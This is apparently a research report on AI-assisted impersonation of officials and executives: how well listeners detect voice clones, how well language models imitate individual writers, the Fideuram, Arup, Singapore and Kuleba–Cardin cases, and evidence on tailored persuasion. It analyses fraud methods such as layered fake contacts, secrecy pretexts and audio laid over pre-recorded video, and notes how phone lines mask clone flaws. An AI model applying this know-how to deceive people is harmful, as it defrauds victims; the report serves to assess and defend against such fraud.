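A voice clone can sound human without sounding like the person it imitates, so researchers ask listeners both whether two clips come from the same speaker and whether a clip is synthetic. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) put the first question to 304 listeners, using the voices of 220 Americans and without telling the listeners that some voices were synthetic. Tang and Groh put it to 1,290 listeners, using the voices of 100 public figures. The table shows how often listeners answered that the two clips came from the same person.

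| What listeners compared | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (all answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts of one real recording | not tested | 91% |
| Two real clips of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Real clips of two different people | 11% | 26% |

The two studies differ most on the real clips. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips through the same web application, whereas the two clips in each of Tang and Groh's pairs came from different interviews, with a different microphone, setting and mood. The clone was less convincing than a second real clip in both studies, by 17 points in one and 10 in the other. But Tang and Groh's listeners failed to recognise the real person nearly a third of the time, so a voice that sounds slightly wrong is weak evidence of fraud.

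Clones also vary widely around these averages. For 58% of Tang and Groh's clones, most listeners thought they were hearing the original speaker, while most heard someone else for 26% and were evenly split on the rest. A fraudster with one of the better clones would fool people much more often than average.

People are only moderately good at telling whether a voice is synthetic. Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 listeners, who correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would get 50%. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes a larger test, run as an online game with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems. Players spotted 71% of the fakes overall but only 61% of those made with commercial systems, which are among the easiest to get.

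The players accepted only 64% of the real clips as real, down from 73% in a similar study in 2021. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. That is plausible, but some of the real clips came from newer collections, which may explain part of the drop.

This suspicion would be a serious problem in an office. If a ministry received 10,000 calls and ten were fake, staff who did as well as the players would catch seven of the fakes but also accuse nearly 3,600 genuine callers. They would soon stop challenging people, and more fakes would get through.

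Practice helps only a little. Müller and Choong's players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 rounds were right 71% of the time. Some of that gain may reflect weaker players giving up. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but didn't make their answers more accurate.

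Listeners may also rely on the wrong clues. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played short openings of scam calls to 22 people, who were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Many took pauses and filler words such as "um" as signs of a human speaker, but the synthetic clips contained them too. The study is small and used generic voices, so it is better evidence about these clues than about how well people detect clones of a particular person.

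### Listeners who know the speaker

In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener couldn't name the person in the real recording. A private secretary who speaks to the minister every day knows the minister's voice far better than that. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) found in *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* that people reliably recognise voices they know personally, even as those voices vary. Brain responses also suggested that people represent such voices in more detail.

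A friend might notice flaws in a cloned voice. In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) had 47 people rate recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rate the same voices. The people who knew the voices rated the clones lower than the recordings, or about the same, on trustworthiness, competence and attractiveness. The strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Friends therefore seem to react to inaccuracies that strangers miss, but the study measured impressions, not whether anyone would refuse a clone's request.

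Knowing a lot about a speaker can also mislead a listener. *Synthetic celebs, fabricated family*, published by CREST, a British security research centre, describes preliminary work by Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University. Her 120 participants spotted about 73% of fakes of Linus Sebastian, a celebrity with a limited fan base, but only 63% of fakes of Donald Trump. One listener thought the speaker was an "idiot" and concluded that it must really be Trump. The study used only two celebrities, so the gap may just reflect better Trump clones, and knowing Trump from television is not like working for him. Still, the comment shows that a listener can judge a voice by whether the words fit their opinion of the speaker.

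The closest test to a real attack is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a study with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice that appeared to come from the person's own number. The calls were highly persuasive. The trusted number will have helped, so the study doesn't show how well the voice would have worked without it, and seven pairs are too few to give a reliable success rate.

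### Phone lines and video calls

Most listening tests use cleaner sound than a phone provides. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) describes a test set that imitates an ordinary phone line by removing all sound below 300 hertz and above 3,400 hertz and then compressing the rest. This could hide a clone's flaws as well as the details by which a friend would recognize the real voice. A bad line also gives the caller an innocent excuse for sounding odd. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) points out that software detectors that do well on laboratory recordings often get worse after phone compression. Unlike people in a laboratory test, a secretary on the phone is thinking about the request rather than listening for fakes.

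A long call does give the target more evidence to judge by. In a follow-up by Barrington and colleagues with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for clips of people reading a script and 77% for clips of spontaneous answers. The researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. But their spontaneous clones were made by synthesisers reading out transcripts of unscripted speech, and listeners may have detected them partly because the delivery didn't match the words. An impostor using voice conversion would supply natural pauses and emphasis, so the advice might work less well.

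Results are mixed on how well people can spot deepfake videos, which show real people saying or doing things they didn't. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which viewers did only slightly better than chance at telling real videos of people talking from fake ones, and another in which viewers judged political speeches correctly at least 80% of the time. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies in which people judged correctly about 55.5% of the time across all kinds of deepfake and 62% of the time for audio.

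Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people detected both AI-generated faces and voices better than chance, but that these were separate abilities, so being good at detecting one doesn't guarantee being good at detecting the other.

Newer video studies also rely on recordings. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) tested 110 people and *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) tested 195. Such tests can't show how often people would notice a replaced face in a live meeting, where they can't replay a suspicious moment but can ask the caller a question. The impostor also has to keep the face convincing through every turn of the head and can't pick the best take.

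### Imitated writing

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* tests whether models can pass as particular people in writing. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. They gave six models three reviews by each person, totaling roughly 2,000 words, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. Software converted each text into numbers and measured the distance between texts. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, compared with 0.37 for two reviews by different people. An imitation passed if it was less than 0.26 from the originals.

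Five of the models passed at most 2.5% of the time. Their imitations were on average between 0.38 and 0.49 from the originals, further than a review by a different person typically is. Detailed instructions about style made little difference to most models. Only Gemini 3 Pro did much better, passing 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. Under each set of instructions, its reviews contained around 700 sentences that exactly matched the samples. The reviewers themselves had repeated only 58 sentences between their two sets of reviews.

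Gupta and Ishihara reasonably don't count copying as imitating a style, but it might be enough for a forger. Officials often repeat stock phrases, so a letter assembled from a minister's favourite sentences could look normal. The models also date from around the start of 2026, so current ones may do better.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, got a similar result with emails, text messages and tweets. They had GPT-4o rewrite text in the styles of real people, then applied methods that forensic linguists use to check who wrote something. The imitations did not pass as the real person's writing. Some methods rejected them more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, partly because the model's vocabulary was too varied. However, both studies tested simple prompts, and Gupta and Ishihara cite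 an earlier study in which more elaborate attacks evaded such methods up to 78% of the time.

Fine-tuning a model on a person's writing can produce a much closer imitation than prompting does. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared AI imitations of well-known authors with imitations by trained human writers. Readers who had trained as writers strongly preferred the human versions when the model had only a prompt and a few examples. When the model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, these readers had an estimated 74% chance of choosing the AI version as closer to the author's style, and general readers had an 80% chance. Many politicians have given enough speeches to fill several books, so there is enough text to try the same with them.

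Whether a forged letter works depends on who checks it. Few people run an email through authorship software, which needs genuine samples for comparison. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) found that people who received text messages tailored to them did no better than chance at telling which ones AI had written. One participant ruled out AI because the message pressed for an immediate reply. Official letters may be even easier to fake, because staff often draft them in a standard form that leaves little of a minister's own style to copy. Fake tweets are easier to detect, and a simple classifier could usually tell imitations of members of Congress from their real posts.

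### What a model of the person adds

A familiar voice can remind listeners of a person without making everything else about the speaker seem familiar. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, gave an animated character the cloned voice of someone the participants knew. One test used a lecturer's voice with 17 of the lecturer's students, and the other used an online personality's voice with 65 followers. The known voice did little to make people rate the character's personality like the real person's. In the larger test, it brought the ratings closer on extraversion but not on trust, likeability or competence. The stiff animation will have weakened the effect, which wouldn't be a problem in a phone call.

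The rest of the impression has to come from what the caller says. A model of the minister's behaviour could suggest a request she might really make, or answer an unexpected question as she would. Over several days, it could also keep track of what the impostor had already said. How much this matters depends on the call. In a 20-second call asking the secretary to send a document, the impostor mainly needs to know that the document exists. If the secretary asks whether to move Thursday's meeting, a model built from public speeches may produce a reply in the right tone, but it will have no information about what the minister and her secretary agreed yesterday.

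No published experiment seems to have tested whether adding a behavioural model makes a cloned voice or face more convincing. A direct test would give two groups of impostors the same voice clone, give only one group a model of the person, and have both groups call people who know that person well. For now, we have to rely on evidence about parts of the problem.

That evidence is mixed. The simulated Supreme Court justices rarely objected when a lawyer baited them or switched sides, and an impostor's model could likewise fail to react to something unexpected. But software can already hold a persuasive conversation when it isn't imitating a specific person. Bhatti and colleagues cite one automated calling system that obtained sensitive information from many of the people it called in controlled experiments, and another that retains earlier turns of the conversation. *AI voice phishing performs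 on par with human scammers* reports a survey experiment in which 4,100 American adults heard or read scam calls by AI systems and by people. A generic caller from the bank can invent a name and a manner, but an impostor posing as a minister has to match what her secretary remembers of her.

The most telling case of an imitation lasting longer than one call didn't involve AI. Zeng and Nini describe how Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie in 2012 during a cruise around the world, then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons. Forensic linguists later found that he used them differently from her, but the emails had fooled at least some of the people who knew her best. It helped that he knew her life intimately and that the long journey made her absence easy to explain.

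A language model working from an official's public record would have plenty of text to imitate but almost no private knowledge. Stolen emails would supply some of that knowledge, but they would help a human impostor just as much. A well-briefed person speaking through a cloned voice can already improvise, so a behavioural model would have to outperform that person to make a single call more convincing. The model's clearer advantage is cost, because it could hold many conversations at once.

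## What have people impersonating officials and executives achieved?

People posing as executives and ministers have obtained as much as €95 million in a single fraud, and one held a live video call with an American senator. Most of their methods are older than voice cloning. No public account shows that anyone used AI to profile a target, although investigators have rarely been able to find out.

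### How Fideuram sent €95 million abroad

*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) draws on a Milan court's seizure decree to describe how an impersonator deceived the chairman of Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. On 23 February 2026 the chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The sender said Intesa was urgently buying an international bank and that the payments had to go through Fideuram to keep the deal secret. The message didn't come from the number Molesini had for Messina, but its familiar tone and references convinced him.

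The sum was plausible. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) points out that Fideuram manages about €450 billion and that nearly €100 million is normal for this kind of deal.

Molesini then heard from a man calling himself Paolo Nastasi, the managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. The man asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent him a power of attorney, apparently signed by Intesa's top management, and eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead. Molesini knew the real Nastasi, who was not involved. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), he recognised Nastasi's voice on the phone because the fraudsters had cloned it.

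Molesini still needed someone to make the payments, so the fraudsters had already written to Fideuram's head of finance, posing as the company's chief executive, to say that Molesini would soon ask for urgent and confidential transfers. When Molesini did ask, the head of finance took the request as confirmation. Requiring two people to approve a payment does little good if the fraudsters have reached both of them. The request also came from the real chairman, so the head of finance had no imitation to spot in it.

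The money left in eleven transfers over three days. Williams gives the total and the amounts for the first and last days, and subtracting those two amounts from the total gives the amount for 24 February.

| Date | Transfers | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | A Portuguese company | €4.98 million |
| 24 February | 6 | Other Portuguese companies | about €47.6 million |
| 25 February | 4 | A company with an account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong | €42.565 million |

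On 25 February a Portuguese bank, Banco BPI, warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious, and Fideuram's own checks then exposed the fraud. Fideuram recovered everything it had sent to Hong Kong that day. It had also sent about €52.6 million to Portuguese companies over the previous two days, and the authorities froze the €13.1 million of this that Banco BPI still held. The other €39.5 million, about three-quarters, was lost because it had already moved through other accounts towards cryptocurrency platforms.

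Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports different totals. It says the authorities recovered roughly €53 million and €36 million is missing, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. The decree's figures add up, so they are probably more reliable, at least for the time when the court issued it.

Milan prosecutors are investigating one foreign national. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) says that this person's name may itself be false. Molesini, who is not under investigation, resigned in March.

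### Fake video meetings in Singapore and Hong Kong

In May 2026 Singapore's police disclosed a more elaborate scam. Malay Mail reports that a businessman received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, telling him to attend a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. He then received an email with a letter of guarantee bearing the prime minister's forged signature. The letter requested urgent funding related to the situation in the Strait of Hormuz and promised the government would repay him within 15 days. He also had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and send a copy of his identity card.

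He then joined a Zoom call. CNA's *How a victim lost US$3.8 million in Singapore deepfake Zoom scam* lists the apparent participants: the prime minister, President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, a cabinet minister, representatives of Singapore's central bank, Canada's foreign minister and a senior adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates. The fake prime minister closed the meeting by thanking the victim for coming. A supposed lawyer then talked him into transferring at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million) to a company's bank account. He later became suspicious, contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet and learned that he had been scammed.

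The police recovered footage of the call, which makes this one of the few cases with physical evidence of the imitation. Mothership's *Fake Zoom call with PM Wong* (2026) reports that investigators noticed that the sound didn't match the speakers' lips, all the speech came from a single Zoom account, and the backgrounds were distorted. The police concluded that someone had laid false audio over pre-recorded video.

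That made the fraud much easier, because the fraudsters didn't have to keep a false face steady in real time and the fake prime minister never had to answer a question. They needed a script that sounded like a government briefing and thanked the guest. The guest probably didn't expect to say much in front of a president and officials from three governments.

The same approach had worked in Hong Kong two years earlier. In January 2024 someone posing as the chief financial officer of Arup, a British engineering firm, messaged an employee about a confidential transaction. Il Post, which describes the victim only as a financial institution, says that the message made the employee suspicious. The employee stopped doubting it after a video conference in which a fake version of the finance chief confirmed the request. Everyone else on the call was fake too. The employee sent about US$25 million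 in 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police said that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage, and that the fake participants gave orders but hardly interacted with the employee.

The Arup and Singapore cases are good evidence that the AI made a difference. The Arup employee doubted the message until the meeting, and the Singapore victim paid only after the call. By contrast, Molesini may have believed Messina's impersonator before he heard a cloned voice.

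### A defence minister, two hostages and Massimo Moratti

Early in 2025, a caller using the name of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asked Massimo Moratti, an oil magnate and former owner of the football club Inter Milan, for €1 million to free two hostages in the Middle East. The hostages didn't exist, but the story was topical because Iran had released an Italian journalist only weeks before. Moratti sent nearly the whole sum to an overseas account. Crosetto made the fraud public after hearing from people the callers had approached, and the authorities later recovered almost all the money.

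The callers also tried other rich Italians, who according to Italian newspapers included Giorgio Armani and Patrizio Bertelli of Prada. Moratti is the only one known to have paid. A private donor to a secret rescue also has few people to consult, unlike a bank, which has a finance department.

Moratti's caller used an old method. From 2015 a gang posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked wealthy people for secret help to ransom French hostages. On video calls, one of the gang wore a silicone mask and sat in a poorly lit imitation of a minister's office. They took more than €50 million, around fifty times what Moratti paid, before the police caught them. The mask's success suggests that people will overlook a lot when a minister seems to be asking for help in a crisis.

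### Calls to senators, governors and foreign ministers

Impostors who target officials usually want information, access to an account or an embarrassing quotation. The results are harder to measure because there are no financial losses to count.

The most technically ambitious known attempt targeted Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee. In September 2024 his office received an email asking for a video call with Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. The man on screen looked and sounded like Kuleba and talked with Cardin live. He then pressed Cardin on the coming American election and on whether Ukraine should fire long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin and his staff found this out of character, ended the call and alerted the State Department, which confirmed that the caller wasn't Kuleba.

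The Cipher Brief's *Lawmakers ‘Bullseye and Bait’ in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns* (2025) says the caller wanted sensitive information about Ukrainian weapons. It adds that people briefed on the FBI's investigation suspect Russia and think the caller may also have wanted statements to use as propaganda. Cardin was deceived at first, but there is no sign that he revealed a secret. The imitation of Kuleba's face and voice stayed convincing for longer than the imitation of his conduct. Either a better model of how Kuleba talks to senators or more patience from the impostor might have kept the call going.

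An impostor posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable that American newspapers obtained in July 2025. The impostor used the messaging app Signal under a display name resembling Rubio's official email address, left voicemails for at least two of them and invited another to chat. The department thought the aim was to get information or access to accounts. An American official told reporters that the attempts had failed and weren't very sophisticated. Accounts of the episode often exaggerate it. The Cipher Brief, for example, says that fake recordings of Rubio "deceived at least five government officials and three foreign ministers", which is a much stronger claim than the cable supports.

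The same cable described a Russia-linked hacker who posed as an invented State Department official. This may often be more sensible than impersonating a real one, because there is no voice to clone and there are no colleagues who might notice an odd turn of phrase. The target only has to believe that the department employs such a person.

In a third American case, reported by The Wall Street Journal in May 2025, someone had been contacting senators, governors and business leaders while posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Some of them heard a voice that sounded like hers. Wiles told associates that someone had hacked the contacts on her phone, which would explain how the impostor had their numbers. Some recipients grew suspicious when the impostor asked questions about the president that Wiles should have been able to answer. Others noticed that the messages were more formal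 than hers. The impostor could not have learned the answers from public speeches or from a digital twin built from them.

### What the FBI has warned about

That same month, the FBI publicly warned that since April 2025 people had been impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former federal or state officials, or people they knew. After building some rapport, the impostor would suggest moving to another messaging app and send a link that gave access to the target's account. The impostor could then use that account to find the target's contacts and message them under a name they trusted.

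In a December 2025 update, the FBI traced the activity back to 2023 and reported that impostors had also posed as White House staff, cabinet members and members of Congress. Their targets included officials' relatives and personal acquaintances. The FBI said the impostors discussed subjects the target knew well, or offered a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board. They then asked for an authentication code, a copy of a passport, a money transfer abroad or an introduction to someone else.

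These approaches involve some knowledge of the target, since a trade lawyer and a retired general would want to talk about different things. An impostor could get that knowledge from a professional networking page. The notices don't include the number of people deceived or what the impostors learned, so they are much better evidence of persistent attempts than of success.

### The cases side by side

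| Case | Impersonated person | Target | Channel and reported AI | Pretext | Result | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | Chief financial officer and colleagues | Employee in Hong Kong | Message, then video meeting with deepfakes | Confidential transaction | About US$25 million lost | Employee checked with head office |
| Cardin, 2024 | Dmytro Kuleba | US senator | Email, then live video call with a deepfake | Talks on Ukraine | No known disclosure | Questions seemed out of character |
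| Moratti, 2025 | Guido Crosetto | Retired football club owner | Phone; voice clone reported | Ransom for hostages | Nearly €1 million paid, almost all recovered | Crosetto went public |
| Rubio, 2025 | Marco Rubio | At least five officials, including three foreign ministers | Signal texts and voicemails; voice clone reported | Invitation to talk | Reportedly failed | State Department cable |
| Fideuram, 2026 | Intesa's chief executive and an outside lawyer | Bank chairman, then head of finance | WhatsApp, email and phone; voice clone reported | Secret acquisition | €95 million sent, about €39.5 million missing | Warning from a receiving bank |
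| Singapore, 2026 | Prime minister and other officials | Businessman | WhatsApp, email and video meeting with deepfakes | Emergency funding | At least S$4.9 million lost | Victim contacted the real official |

The most expensive frauds all used a story that included a reason for secrecy. A confidential takeover or a hostage negotiation explains why the request is unusual and why the target mustn't ask anyone about it. The target may also be flattered to be asked to take part.

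The fraudsters rarely relied on a single imitation. At Fideuram, they used a supposed chief executive, a supposed lawyer and a set of documents that backed up the story. In Singapore, the victim dealt with a supposed cabinet secretary, prime minister and lawyer. Each new contact looked like independent evidence, although the same people were behind them all. A target who doubts the first message may feel reassured by the second, but the second should not count as evidence until someone has checked it through a channel the impostor doesn't control.

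### How much did the impostors know about their targets?

Of the frauds committed for money, the Fideuram fraud seems to have required the most knowledge. The fraudsters knew that Molesini answered to Messina's group and that he knew Nastasi. They also knew who at the bank could move the money, and they had working phone numbers for two senior people. They wrote to Molesini in a tone he accepted as Messina's.

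Much of this could have come from company websites, news reports and conference programmes. The tone and the phone numbers are harder to explain. Somebody may have read real messages between the two men, bought stolen contact data, or made a good guess at how one Italian banker writes to another, but published accounts don't show which. A language model could have helped to collect the public facts and draft the messages, but an experienced fraudster could also have done this in an afternoon without one.

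The fraud in Singapore owed much to how the fraudsters chose their target. The police say they went after business professionals who had already dealt with government officials, for whom a message from the Cabinet Secretary would be less strange. The fraudsters needn't have known anything about the victim's character, because the letter, the meeting and the promise of repayment would have served for any wealthy person on the list. The callers in Italy likewise used their ransom story on one rich person after another.

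The facts useful to the impersonators were who obeys whom, who trusts whom, and who can sign. These do not resemble the personality scores and predicted decisions that researchers have tried to extract from people's records. An organisation chart with phone numbers would have helped the Fideuram gang more than an accurate estimate of Molesini's conscientiousness.

Fraudsters may still have used AI for profiling without leaving any public sign of it. Victims can describe or record a cloned voice or a false video, but a profile stays on the fraudster's computer. The police would normally find it only by seizing that computer or persuading an accomplice to talk. Investigators in Milan had got no further than a name that may not be real, which they traced through $4,260 credited to an online casino account, a tiny fraction of the missing money. Even if an AI system had written every message to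 Molesini after studying years of Messina's interviews, the public evidence would look much the same.

### How much was ordinary fraud?

Il Post calls the Fideuram sequence typical of "CEO fraud", in which criminals pose as an executive to get an employee to authorise a payment. il Giornale lists earlier losses at Italian companies, including €18 million at the engineering group Maire Tecnimont in a 2018 fraud that resembled the Fideuram case in several details. Posing as the group's chief executive, impostors emailed the head of its Indian subsidiary. They then staged conference calls with several people, one of whom posed as a lawyer based in Switzerland. The calls could have worked without voice cloning. The pretext was a secret acquisition in China, and the money went to Hong Kong.

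The suspect in the Milan inquiry may be linked to an earlier fraud. Williams reports that the same name appears in US Justice Department records for a man sentenced in 2018 to 43 months in prison. He had belonged to a ring that took in just over a million dollars by posing as executives and asking employees to pay for "secret" takeovers. Williams adds that this proves nothing about Fideuram.

The difference between one million and 95 million is not necessarily due to AI. The fraudsters in the Tecnimont and false Le Drian cases took tens of millions with actors and a mask, and Fideuram was an unusually rich target. Ordinary email fraud also causes far larger total losses than anything in this section. In 2024 the FBI received some 21,000 complaints of business email compromise, in which a criminal sends payment instructions from a hacked or lookalike account. The reported losses came to about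 $2.8 billion, and the FBI did not separate out the cases that involved AI.

Asking what the fraudsters would have needed without AI is a fairer way to judge its contribution. For Fideuram, they would have needed either a mimic good enough to pass for a lawyer Molesini knew or someone to pose as a lawyer he didn't know. For Singapore, they would have needed several lookalikes. Cloning therefore matters most when the target expects to see or hear someone familiar, and less when a stranger would do. It also makes repeated attempts easier, since a gang doesn't have to find a new actor for each minister.

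Criminals seem to be making more of these attempts. Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise*, reports that criminals across Southeast Asia are increasingly cloning national leaders to commit fraud. In Milan, prosecutors are investigating two more thefts from banks. According to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026), a manager at one bank authorised payments of about €24 million in May 2026, and a smaller bank lost about €2 million. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* names the victims as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. Both complaints mention cloned voices, and the fraudsters moved the larger sum through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. Prosecutors have so far found no link between the three thefts, so the method may have spread to more than one gang.

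### Which cases never become public?

The Fideuram theft took place in February, but the public didn't hear about it until late September, when the newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the story. In between, the chairman of a large bank resigned "for personal reasons" without further explanation. News of the other two Milan cases came a day after the first story. Until then, the public did not know that three banks had lost control of about €121 million between them, and without a leak it might never have found out. Banks have a reason to keep such thefts quiet, since customers pay them to look after their money.

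Failed attempts are also missing, because people who ignore a strange message usually don't report it. Without them, nobody can calculate a success rate. The 2025 calls in Crosetto's name are a partial exception, because several of the people approached spoke up. Most of those attempts seem to have failed.

The public record of impersonation omits different cases for theft and for espionage. Stolen money is missing from somebody's accounts, so a successful fraud usually comes to light, at least inside the organisation. If someone posing as a minister gets a real minister to talk frankly about a negotiation, nothing is missing afterwards, so the victim may never find out, and one who does may not want to tell anyone. The frauds on the public record are therefore mostly successful, while the attempts to get information are mostly unsuccessful. The record would look like this even if bankers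 and senators were equally easy to fool, so it is weak evidence that senators are more alert.

Two Russian pranksters, known as Vovan and Lexus, have achieved the second kind of success. In January 2023 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, talked by video about interest rates and the economy with someone he thought was Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The pranksters put their recording online, which an intelligence service would not have done. In April, after the recording had appeared, the Fed acknowledged the conversation and said that Powell had revealed nothing sensitive.

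The pranksters' calls also show why claims that an impersonation used AI should be treated with caution. In 2021, one of the pranksters wore make-up to pose as Leonid Volkov, an ally of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, in video meetings with European politicians, and newspapers wrongly called it a deepfake. In 2022, the mayor of Berlin spoke to someone posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, and her office also suspected a deepfake. German journalists traced the footage to a real interview with Klitschko, which the pranksters appear to have cut up and replayed.

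It is similarly uncertain whether some of the newer cases involved AI. Reuters says that the fraudsters who deceived Moratti used AI to mimic the minister's voice, but il Giornale counts that case among the precedents and calls the cloned voice at Fideuram a leap beyond them. A good human mimic could have deceived Moratti. The claim that the Fideuram voice was cloned rests on Corriere's reconstruction and Reuters' two anonymous sources, and none of the reports mentions a recording of the call or a forensic test. Molesini's belief that he heard Nastasi is strong evidence that the imitation was good, but not evidence of how it was made. The evidence is stronger in the Singapore case because the police have the video.

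People also have reasons to prefer the AI explanation. Victims look less careless if they were fooled by advanced technology than if they trusted an unknown number. Companies that sell deepfake detectors have a commercial interest in blaming deepfakes, and journalists get a better headline from a story about AI.

Incident databases can make such claims look firmer than they are. *Singapore Businessman Scammed via Deepfake Impersonation of Government Officials* is an entry in the OECD's monitor of reported AI harms. Software wrote its summary and its reasons for calling the case an AI incident, using three press articles that all followed the same police announcement. The label is almost certainly right in this case, but the same process would have labelled the 2021 impersonation of Volkov an AI incident too, because press reports at the time called it a deepfake. Anyone counting entries to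 measure the growth of AI fraud would therefore be partly counting how often journalists use the word "deepfake".

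## Does tailoring a message to one person make it more persuasive?

AI-written messages can change people's political opinions, but tailoring them to each reader seems to add little. In the largest experiment so far, tailoring added less than half a percentage point. It helps more with phishing emails, which only have to get someone to click a link. There is very little evidence about officials, and the best-known experiment on them measured whether they answered letters rather than changed their decisions.

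### The effect of a message and the effect of tailoring it

Suppose researchers want to know what persuades people to support a new fuel tax. They randomly divide 4,000 people into four equal groups, give three groups a message in favour of the tax, and then ask everyone to rate their support for it from 0 to 100.

| What the group read | Average support |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0 |
| A generic message | 58.0 |
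| A message tailored to the reader | 58.4 |
| A message tailored to a different kind of reader | 55.0 |

The tailored message raised support by 8.4 percentage points, which is its total persuasive effect. Personalisation added only 0.4 points, because the generic message raised support by 8. A study with no generic message would report the 8.4 points, and readers might credit all of them to the tailoring. A study that compared only the tailored and mismatched messages would report a difference of 3.4 points, but 3 of those come from the harm done by the bad match.

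With these invented figures, a well-matched message gains 0.4 points over the generic one and a badly matched message loses 3, so tailoring beats the generic message on average only if the campaign is right about more than 88% of its readers (3 ÷ 3.4). Even the best digital twins of interviewed Americans got more than a quarter of survey answers wrong.

### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence for tailoring is *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which reports seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, an OpenAI model wrote one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants said which they preferred and filled in a Big Five personality questionnaire. The more extraverted they were, the more they tended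 to prefer the first advertisement. Across all the studies, 20 of 33 tests of this kind gave statistically significant results, though matching messages to people's agreeableness didn't work. Telling people that AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no detectable difference.

Most of these tests compared a matching message with a mismatched one, so any difference could come from the good match helping, the bad match hurting, or both. Only the last study included generic advertisements. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike trainers for 297 people whose personality scores the team already had. The purchases were hypothetical. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one, on a scale up to $2,000. When the same people rated both versions,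 the gap was $58. For the trainers, neither comparison showed a significant difference.

People's ratings of how persuasive a message is also don't show whether it changed their minds. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and actual persuasion as separate outcomes, and cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected how much people trusted it, without consistently changing how much they gave to charity.

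*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) looked at donations. Tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in one of its studies but not in the other. Appeals tailored to a different kind of person than the recipient consistently did worst.

### Political messages and debates

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports a test with all four groups from the fuel tax example. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words for 8,587 Americans, each supporting one of four political positions. To tailor a message, the researchers gave the model between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion, occupation and party. Another group read messages based on incorrect facts. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to people's support, compared with reading nothing.

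| Issue | Generic | Tailored | Tailored to incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The generic message was significantly better on China and NATO. Messages based on nine facts were about as persuasive as messages based on one.

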